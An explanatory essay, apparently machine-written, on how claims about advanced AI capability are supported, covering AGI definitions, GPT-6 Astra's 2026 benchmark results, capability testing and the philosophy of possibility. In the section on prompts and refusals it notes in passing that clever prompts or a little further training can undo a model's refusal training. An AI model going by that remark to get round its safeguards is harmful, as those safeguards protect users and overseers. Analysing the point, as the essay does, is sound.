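# How claims about what advanced AI can do are justified: conceivability, extrapolation and demonstrated performance

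## Claims about what AI can do, and three ways of supporting them

"AI can do anything a human can" is a capability claim, a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or will be able to do. A capability is something a system would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, whereas performance is what it did on a particular occasion. Researchers, company executives, investors and governments make capability claims and act on them.

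People support claims about AI's abilities in three main ways. They may argue from conceivability, on the grounds that one can describe a machine with the ability and find no contradiction in the description. They may extrapolate a measured trend beyond the data. Or they may point to demonstrated performance, meaning what existing systems have done.

A claim's wording affects which kind of support is relevant. In a 2025 speech at the University of Toronto, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that a day will come when "AI will do all the things that we can do" (quoted in Shimabukuro, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. He said "I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Evidence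 that supports Sutskever's prediction might not support Brockman's claim about the present.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most current claims concern large language models, which are programs that produce answers by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. In training, developers run the model over a huge body of text, compare its guess at each point with the word that follows, and automatically make small adjustments to the model's many numerical settings so that the guesses improve. A later stage, post-training, refines the model for particular kinds of work. The second International AI Safety Report, which *AI Safety* (2026) excerpts, attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

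In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next word is a broader skill than it sounds. To do it well, he says, a model has to pick up considerable knowledge of the world, and users can then ask it for things its developers never directly trained it to do.

An AI agent is a model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it act over many steps. It might run some code or click a button, then use the result to choose its next action. The harness greatly affects what the agent achieves. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends testing the whole system. The paper admits the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more capable when it is given better tools, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

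A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. One example, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting.

### What a capability claim leaves open

Someone who says that AI can do anything a human can has not specified which system they mean, what range of tasks it can do, when, how reliably or at what cost.

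A claim about what AI can do may concern one model that people can use today, a whole kind of model, or a possible machine that nobody has built. These are easy to confuse even when the evidence is good. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Brockman's remark, on 3 September 2026, and within days disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do than of what Astra can do.

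A single model can also amount to several subjects, depending on the harness it is tested in. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored at best 62.7% in a minimal harness used for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Many news reports compared the higher figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol had taken the test in the minimal harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

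Scope can range from one task to most paid work to everything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, which has five intermediate degrees of breadth. The word "human" is also difficult to pin down because people differ in ability, education and access to tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point unless someone specifies the people, the tasks and the resources. Burnell and colleagues specify the people as a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a much lower bar than the best specialist in each field.

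Claims about when AI will reach a milestone are sensitive to small changes in how the milestone is described. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would take these for the same event. The forecasts predate the current models, so the gap between the two dates is more informative than either date.

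Reliability separates a capability from a lucky success. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a video demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other errands, such as booking a tennis court. The video shows that the system did these things once, but not how often it would succeed with a different contract. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, especially if the task has many steps.

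Cost matters because some claims, such as the 2047 forecast, include it. Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 depending on the settings, and the higher-scoring harness was also cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. At electricity prices, the energy a tester's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Whether a machine is as cheap as a person therefore depends partly on whether one counts the person's pay or only the energy their brain uses.

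A capability claim becomes much more modest when it includes the details. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, using a harness suited to it, in a run that cost about $19,000.

### What each kind of support can establish

Conceivability is the easiest kind of support to obtain. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that in November 2015, when OpenAI was just forming, the founders pictured an AI trained on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse that could then help with any sort of task. The idea was coherent, but no such system existed. At that point the idea supported a research project, but it gave no indication of how long the project would take or whether the money would run out first.

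Even the claim that such a machine is possible in principle, meaning that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, needs a further argument. Sutskever offered one in a speech in Toronto. According to The Decoder, he said that the brain is a biological computer and asked why a digital computer shouldn't be able to do the same things. If the argument works, it supports a claim about some possible machine at some unspecified time, which might or might not be a large language model.

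Extrapolation can estimate when AI will gain a capability. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Another tripling would bring this to ninety minutes by February 2027. That forecast depends on growth continuing at the same rate. It also covers only one kind of system and one kind of task, so a trend in coding gives little direct information about nursing.

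Forecasts can also be too low. Months before Astra, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of the time. Hardly anyone extrapolating from those scores would have predicted Astra's 62.7%.

Of the three, demonstrated performance gives the strongest support, but for the narrowest claims. Astra's score is direct evidence of how well Astra plays games of this type. It also supports weaker claims, because if a machine has learned unfamiliar games without instructions, then doing so is possible, and feasible with the money and computing power of 2026. But showing that something is possible does not show that a machine has done it. The score also does not necessarily show how well Astra would do at work outside the games. ARC Prize notes that its environments, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals,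 and says that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

The table sets four versions of the opening claim against the best that each ground could do for it.

| Claim | Conceivability | Extrapolation | Demonstrated performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some possible machine could do everything a human can | Makes it a coherent hypothesis; possibility needs further argument | Modest support, if progress is broad and shows no sign of stopping | Proves possibility for the tasks done so far |
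| AI systems will do most paid work by a given date | No support for the date | A probability, if the trend tracks paid work and continues | A starting point for the forecast |
| This model reliably does this kind of task at this cost | None | A provisional estimate until someone runs the test | Strong support, if the trials are repeated and realistic |
| This model can do anything a human can, now | None | Very little | Partial support; no finite set of tests covers everything |

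Claims that AI cannot do something have the same parts as claims that it can, and need the same kinds of support. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% was good evidence about its performance in that test but poor evidence about language models in general. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing far more moves than people to solve a new game. It had measured human performance carefully, with about 500 members of the public. Astra then used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels when run in the more favourable harness.

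### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

"Artificial general intelligence" is the most common shorthand for the claim that AI can do anything a human can. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. It has no agreed definition, and current definitions differ in both their wording and the kind of evidence that would satisfy them.

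In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition suggests a way to measure AI, since one can observe who does paid work and how well. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. OpenAI also describes AGI more loosely as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a wording quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). A system could plausibly fit this looser description and still be unable to do most paid work, because much of that work is physical.

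Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object to the economic definition for a different reason in *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". Laws or social resistance might keep a capable system out of the workplace without changing what it can do. They therefore define AGI by a system's potential to do the tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone employs it. For "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to most earlier uses of the term, a system must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It must still demonstrate this ability on tests, even if it is never used in the economy.

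ARC Prize's definition of AGI relies more on possible abilities. It defines an AGI as a system that could learn every skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do, including skills the system has never practised and skills nobody has thought to test. A benchmark can show that a system falls short of this definition but cannot confirm that it meets it, which is presumably why ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the gap that remains.

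In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) informally define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this with tests in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities. Each area is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, with zero for the long-term storage of new memories. Both models are now old, and their scores no longer describe the state of the art.

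A definition of this kind has the advantage that it can be used to judge whether a system qualifies, but the result depends on the choice of tests and how their scores are combined. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory storage would score 90, which sounds close to the goal, although a person who could store no new memories would struggle in most jobs. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but they divide them differently and keep the results separate as a profile. They treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness.

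Aguilera Briones applied several families of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim passed under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychological tests, the DeepMind levels and definitions based on learning new skills. Under the economic definition, it could not be decided without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so the individual verdicts are open to argument, but it is harder to dispute that the definitions give different results for the same systems.

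Part of the disagreement predates current models. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes researchers who regard intelligence as one universal capacity from those who regard it as many separate capacities, each suited to its own circumstances. The first group will tend to see a high score on unfamiliar games as a sign of a general ability that should appear in other tasks too, while the second will see a system that is good at such games. The two groups can therefore agree on the scores and still disagree about how far the result extends.

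### The claims of September 2026

These distinctions now matter in practice because AI systems have recently done much that informed people doubted they would do soon, and people have publicly claimed even more. Besides its ARC-AGI-3 result, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Brockman ended his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

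Researchers who had worked on the idea of AGI for decades were divided. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI had arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", found that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and he thought it still lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to the amount of text and computing power that current models consume. His objection is about efficiency, so it would stand even if a model scored perfectly on a test of ability.

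When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks the term has become a marketing device. AGI Society makes the more limited criticism that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Without one of these, nobody can say which result would show either man to be wrong.

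## What it means for an AI system to have a capability

Every definition of AGI assumes that we can tell whether a system can do a particular thing. With language models this is often unclear. A model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, fail until someone rewords the request, or decline to answer. To decide such cases, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

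Harding and Sharadin's proposal adapts the conditional analysis of human ability, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore in the 1910s. On that analysis, a person is able to do something when they would do it if they tried. Philosophers have long known of counterexamples. For instance, a woman may dance well when she isn't thinking about it, but get so nervous whenever she tries to dance that she only flails about. She still seems able to dance. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that newer theories that treat abilities as dispositions have some of the same problems. Harding and Sharadin want a version of the analysis that is useful for testing models, so they don't need it to fit every human case. They take no position on whether a model is an agent.

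### From a task to test questions

To test whether Kevin, the character in Harding and Sharadin's running example, can tell Ming vases from forgeries, someone could ask him about vases whose origin they know. Each vase is a query, and the success condition is that Kevin's verdict matches the known origin. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is an output of 57.

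A language model also needs the query as text. A prompting strategy is a rule for producing that text, such as "What is x + y?" with the numbers filled in. The same query can be written as many different prompts, and a model may answer some correctly and others incorrectly.

The choice of queries limits what we can conclude from the results. If Kevin sees only vases from the Yuan dynasty, we can infer from his score how he would do on Ming vases only as far as the two kinds resemble each other. For some abilities, such as writing beautiful poetry or making a scientific discovery, it is hard to say in advance what would count as success.

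Anyone testing a language model for a capability must decide what counts as the model. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that only scores the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Other software splits the user's text into tokens, picks the next token from the scores, and may add hidden instructions, block harmful answers or run code. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model. They treat the rest as background conditions, like the lighting when someone inspects a vase.

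They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. Under their rule, anything evaluators keep the same in every test can sensibly count as part of the model, and very elaborate surrounding software may amount to a new model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) turns this into two headings for a test report: the system's identity, including its version and any extra training, and its operational context, such as tools, settings and computing budget. Under these headings, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 belong to one model in two operational contexts.

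### Reliability and "trying"

To show why a single success is not enough, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including the correct answer to any question. Hardly anyone would say that UNIFORM can do mathematics. An ability claim therefore requires success across a range of queries. How high the success rate must be depends on the purpose, and for a harmful capability even occasional success may be a concern.

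Even if Kevin reliably gets a high score, he may not be able to detect forgeries. He might have memorised these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most battered.

A model meets the condition of "trying" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. This does not require a will or an intention. One can often check whether a model is trying by changing the input. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", then changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Suppose the user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question. It will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34. Its correct answer is no evidence that it can add, because it was following an instruction to repeat a number.

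BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When researchers wrote examples on which these shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

The full definition is that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across queries whenever it tries to. To apply it, evaluators run many queries in several set-ups, discard the outputs that don't count as attempts, and measure how often the rest succeed. If they have to discard nearly everything, the few remaining successes are weak evidence that the model can do X.

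Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the method has limits. It cannot distinguish between two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour, as understanding language and perfectly imitating that understanding might. It is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the text should change the output. In these cases researchers may need to examine the model's internal workings. The definition also makes a capability easier to establish than to rule out, because one suitable set-up is enough to establish it, but another set-up might work however many have failed.

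### Competence and performance

The reason for allowing many set-ups comes from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". By contrast, someone who speaks only English fails to understand Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

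Psychologists tell these kinds of failure apart by removing a suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests they expected unsupported things to fall.

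Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised like a child. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

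*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines a language model's competence without mentioning knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This is close to "capability", although a capability claim should state its conditions, which may be far from ideal. The paper compares a student who cheats and passes with a well-prepared student who panics and fails. Judging them only by their marks would overrate the first and underrate the second.

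They argue that AI researchers guard against the first mistake much more than the second. In 2022, for example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Limited computing time can also be an obstacle, since some models fail a problem when they have to answer at once but solve it when they can first write out a long chain of reasoning.

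It is just as easy to overrate a capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deciphered messages in a simple code. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A tester who used only ordinary sentences would have greatly overrated its ability to decipher the code. Newer reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

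The distinction could be used to excuse any failure by blaming it on some obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a genuine obstacle must make performance worse and be separate from the ability in question. People can disagree about whether an obstacle meets the second condition. Models that did well on analogy puzzles with letters did worse when Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models were bad at. Rerunning the puzzles with a counting tool can show whether counting was the difficulty, but one still has to decide whether being good at analogies includes being able to count.

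### The theory behind a score

Whenever evaluators treat a score as a measure of capability, they make decisions of this kind, usually without stating them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators should state these decisions, and describe several theories from the testing of people that evaluators could adopt.

The simplest model of how test scores relate to ability is classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. The errors average out over many questions, so the average mark estimates the ability. Nearly all AI benchmarks report results as an average mark.

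Item response theory takes the difficulty of each question into account. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a is 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by 3, the chance is about 95%. Whether a system can answer a question is then a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no claim requires choosing a cut-off probability.

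Other theories break ability down into skills. Answering "What is 3 + 4 − 1?", for example, takes both addition and subtraction. A skill-based model estimates whether the test-taker has mastered each, while allowing for lucky guesses and careless slips.

All these theories treat a test-taker's mistakes as random, apart from what ability and the questions explain. Jo and Wilson think this is roughly acceptable for people but wrong for AI systems. A model's results can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the program's settings or the earlier conversation. They represent this by adding terms to the equation:

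score on a question = true ability on it + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Asking more questions reduces random error but not necessarily other effects, such as the effect of wording. Most benchmarks word each question in only one way, and the same people or process usually produce all the wordings. If a model does badly with that style of wording, it may do badly throughout the test.

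Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the results of seven fairly small, openly available models, using many rewordings of each question. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at a word-category task, but item response theory gave it a higher ability on the category task because those questions were harder. Scores also depended on which skills an analysis included. An analysis with no separate skill for world knowledge attributed poor film recommendations to weak social reasoning, while one that included it produced markedly higher social-reasoning scores from the same benchmark results.

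They therefore ask evaluators to publish a short card with each result. Evaluators should use the card to explain what a higher score means, what skills the tasks need and how those skills combine, and which sources of variation they averaged over or kept fixed. Where feasible, they should also report whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory.

Some researchers would object that benchmarks are quick engineering tools, or that predicting real-world results matters more than measuring hidden abilities. The first objection is reasonable when a developer is choosing between two versions of a model, but much weaker once a company uses the same score to tell the public what the model can do.

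### Prompts, refusals, teams and further training

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability even if it solves that kind of problem only when the prompt has a particular wording, as long as that wording works across many problems and doesn't give the answers away. But showing that a model has a capability doesn't show that people can use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that success on a test depends on how someone instructs the system, and so in practice on the user's skill.

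Whether a model can do something is harder to judge when it refuses to try. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, such as those for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often the model tries, without changing how well it does when it tries. They point out that clever prompts or a little more training can undo the refusals. A filter that blocks harmful answers also leaves the model's ability intact, although a system made up of the model and a perfect filter would lack that ability.

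*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. More capability always helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a model that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate people may fail a persuasion test. In the paper's experiments, measuring capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than measuring either alone.

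The conditional analysis has a problem with models trained to refuse under every possible prompt. Such a model might still produce hate speech if it tried, but since nothing can make it try, it seems odd to say that it has this capability. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem and suggest also requiring that the model have some practically available action that would lead to the result.

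A group of agents sometimes succeeds where each one fails alone. Van Duijn and colleagues mention Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which language models at first failed to coordinate but played reasonably well after researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The capability belonged to the models and the added steps together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal reason why a list of each part's abilities can miss such a capability. A diagram whose arrows mean "having this capability is enough to obtain that one" cannot show that two capabilities together produce a third. If one agent can find flaws in software and another can write code to exploit a known flaw, separate tests may not reveal that the pair can break into a computer. The same applies when one member of the team is a person, so a claim about what "AI" can do should then include how much the person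 contributed.

Harding and Sharadin hold that further training creates a new model, because it differs only in degree from the original training. If a model succeeds at a task only after further training, then strictly this doesn't show that the original model could do it. But if very little training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and the amount of computing required could serve as a measure of how hard the ability was to bring out. This idea is useful only if the amount of training is limited, since otherwise an untrained network would count as able to do everything that training could teach it.

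### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. With 35 attempts, that chance is slightly better than even, and with 228 it is 99%.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, whether it "can" solve the problem depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. If the task is to find a proof that a computer can check, software can run 100 independent attempts, discard the failures and deliver a valid proof 87% of the time. If the task is to diagnose a rare illness and there is no further test, a doctor gets 100 answers, of which about two are right, and picking one at random gives the right diagnosis 2% of the time. With an imperfect check that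 accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about 29% of the accepted answers will be right.

In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a model with a 2% success rate is not reliable, so it lacks the capability, but a system that runs the model many times and uses a good checker to select an answer may have it. This doesn't work for every model. If UNIFORM had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer would be about 1 in 10^47, too low for any feasible number of attempts.

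The calculation also holds only if the model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt at the same problem. A model that always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the other 98 also averages 2%, but repeated attempts would not help it solve any of the 98. Testers have to run the same problem many times to distinguish the two cases.

Repeated attempts are useful only when success can be recognized and failures do little harm. Someone guessing a password can see at once when a guess works, and may lose little by being wrong. A robot surgeon may not get a second attempt. In a long task where every step must succeed, each added step lowers the chance of success. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a 100-step job only about 13% of the time.

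## From imagining an ability to showing that it is possible

Nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet. People who claim that a future machine could do everything humans do therefore often begin from the fact that they can imagine one. Written out in full, their argument has three steps:

1. We can conceive of a machine that does everything people do.
2. Whatever we can conceive of is possible.
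3. People can build whatever is possible.

The argument does not establish that people can build such a machine, because "possible" has to mean different things in its second and third steps.

### Kinds of possibility

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of possibility. The first three definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), and the last describes a practical kind that matters to engineers.

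| Kind | What it requires | Example that fails this test but passes any above it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Consistency with the laws of logic | A program that both stops and never stops |
| Metaphysical | Truth in at least one "possible world", a complete way reality could have been | Water that contains no hydrogen |
| Physical | Consistency with the laws of nature | A spaceship that travels faster than light |
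| Feasible | Knowledge, data, computing power and money that people could actually have | Finding a 256-bit encryption key by trying every one |

Anything that passes a test in this table also passes the tests above it. If engineers have built something, it is physically possible, and if it is physically possible, it is logically possible. Inferences in the other direction need further evidence. The metaphysical row is the most disputed. David Chalmers thinks it coincides with the logical row, while Sydney Shoemaker thinks it coincides with the physical one.

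The second step of the argument establishes metaphysical possibility at best. Anyone can picture a spaceship overtaking a beam of light, but we can't learn from the picture whether physics allows it. The third step concludes that people can build something, which is a claim about feasibility. It therefore has to get all the way from metaphysical possibility to a working machine, and the argument depends mostly on this step.

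Even if an ability is physically possible, builders still have to find a design that works. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 64 characters, which anyone could type in a minute or so, but someone searching for the right key by trial and error would face about 10^77 candidates. Similarly, there might be numerical settings that would make a language model do everything people do, but no affordable training method that would find them.

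### Is conceivability a guide to possibility?

Menzies notes in *Possibility and Conceivability* that Descartes, Berkeley and Hume all treated conceivability as the mark of possibility. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume endorsed the maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He argued that we conclude a golden mountain could exist because we can form the idea of one, and that we regard a mountain without a valley as impossible because we can form no idea of it.

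The maxim is attractive partly because it is hard to see how else we could learn what is possible. We cannot observe things that merely could have been. If we don't learn about them through imagination, we need another explanation of how we know, for example, that a sofa could have stood on the other side of the room.

Saul Kripke's work in the 1970s made it harder to defend the maxim that whatever can be imagined is possible. Before chemists discovered that water is H2O, someone could have imagined water without hydrogen. But according to Kripke, nothing without hydrogen could have been water, so that person would have been imagining a different liquid that looked and tasted the same.

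Stephen Yablo defended a more cautious version of the maxim in 1993. On his account, a person finds something conceivable if they can imagine, without filling in every detail, a world that they take to make it true. Doing so gives them some justification for believing that the thing is possible, but later evidence can overturn it. Yablo compares this with eyesight, which is sometimes wrong but still gives us good reason to believe what we see. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since we understand optical illusions much better than mistakes about possibility.

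Chalmers argued in 2002 for a stronger connection, in which conceivability guarantees possibility if it is both ideal and positive. Conceivability is ideal if no amount of better reasoning would undermine it, so seeming conceivable at first glance is not enough. It is positive if we can coherently imagine a situation in which the claim is true, whereas merely failing to rule the claim out is negative conceivability. To handle the water example, Chalmers also distinguishes two senses of possibility. In one sense, it is a real possibility that the clear liquid in lakes and rivers could have turned out not to be H2O. In the other, given that it did turn out to be H2O, water could not have been anything else.

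Chalmers's version avoids counterexamples that rest on a hidden contradiction, because ideal reasoning would have found the contradiction. But people are not ideal reasoners, so they may never know that they have met the condition. Some critics also apply the principle to itself. They argue that it is conceivable that the principle is false, so by the principle it is possibly false, and therefore it cannot guarantee that whatever is conceivable is possible.

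Peter van Inwagen doubts that we can learn much about remote possibilities by imagining them. *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, by Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, sets out his argument, which he gave most fully in 1998. He accepts that we know of many ordinary possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he thinks we have no idea whether there could be a three-inch sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light.

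Van Inwagen's reason is that to call something possible is to say that it belongs to some complete and coherent reality. To imagine a reality containing transparent iron, we would have to work out the structure of the metal in about as much detail as physicists use to explain superconductivity. People usually imagine much less. They might picture a Nobel Prize winner showing a cheering crowd something that looks like a lump of glass and calling it iron, but nothing in this scene makes the lump iron. He also compares imagination to eyesight, but he emphasises its limited range. We trust our eyes about nearby objects and should withhold judgment about those too far away to see clearly.

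*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's test and objects that van Inwagen's argument would rule out too much. If missing detail defeats the claim about iron, it also seems to threaten the claim that a table could have been elsewhere, since hardly anyone who says this has worked out the rest of that world in detail. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object instead that van Inwagen assumes possible worlds exist, which is far from obvious. They still find support for a weaker sceptical thesis, which they think is enough to justify his advice to be wary of arguments that rest on remote possibilities.

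Timothy Williamson's account helps explain why the table seems easier than the iron. Suppose a rock slides down a mountain and stops in a bush. If we wonder where it would have gone without the bush, we picture it bouncing on into the lake below. We can do this well because we have seen many things roll downhill. Williamson thinks we judge possibilities with the same skill, by supposing that something is so and checking whether a contradiction follows. On this view, our imagination should be most reliable about things that resemble what we already know. Hartl (2016) likewise argues that analogy with known cases can support a claim of possibility to varying degrees.

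Imagining a machine that does everything people do is much like imagining a Nobel ceremony without imagining the work that earned the prize. We picture a screen showing a correct diagnosis, then a new proof, then a good joke. We don't picture how the machine produces them, and the scene doesn't show whether it could handle the next request.

Unlike transparent iron, which has to be iron, the imagined machine can be made of anything and work in any way. A claim that leaves the mechanism open is more likely to be true, since only one of all conceivable designs has to work, but it doesn't help engineers find that design. The case for possibility is stronger when it starts from something that exists, such as a machine that already does some of the tasks, or the human brain.

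### A program that cannot exist

Computer programs sometimes run forever. It would be useful to have a program that could examine any other program and its input, and always report correctly whether that program will eventually stop. Such a tool seems easy to conceive of, because programmers already find many endless loops by reading code, and one can imagine a better tool that finds them all.

A short proof shows that such a tool is impossible. Suppose someone has written it, and call it Checker. We can then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if Checker outputs "it stops", and stops if Checker outputs "it runs forever".

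Now we run Contrary on its own text. If Checker's verdict is that Contrary stops, Contrary runs forever. If the verdict is that it runs forever, it stops. Checker is wrong in both cases, so no program can always be right about whether a program stops.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) discusses a closely related result that he had proved in the 1930s. It holds even for a computer with unlimited memory and time, so no future hardware will get around it. Chalmers would say that Checker was conceivable at first glance but not ideally conceivable. Whoever imagined it had not noticed that it would also have to judge programs built to contradict it.

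The proof refutes the claim that a machine could answer every question, but not the narrower claim that a machine could do everything a human can. A program can still give correct verdicts on many other programs and report "unknown" for the rest, which is roughly what a human programmer does.

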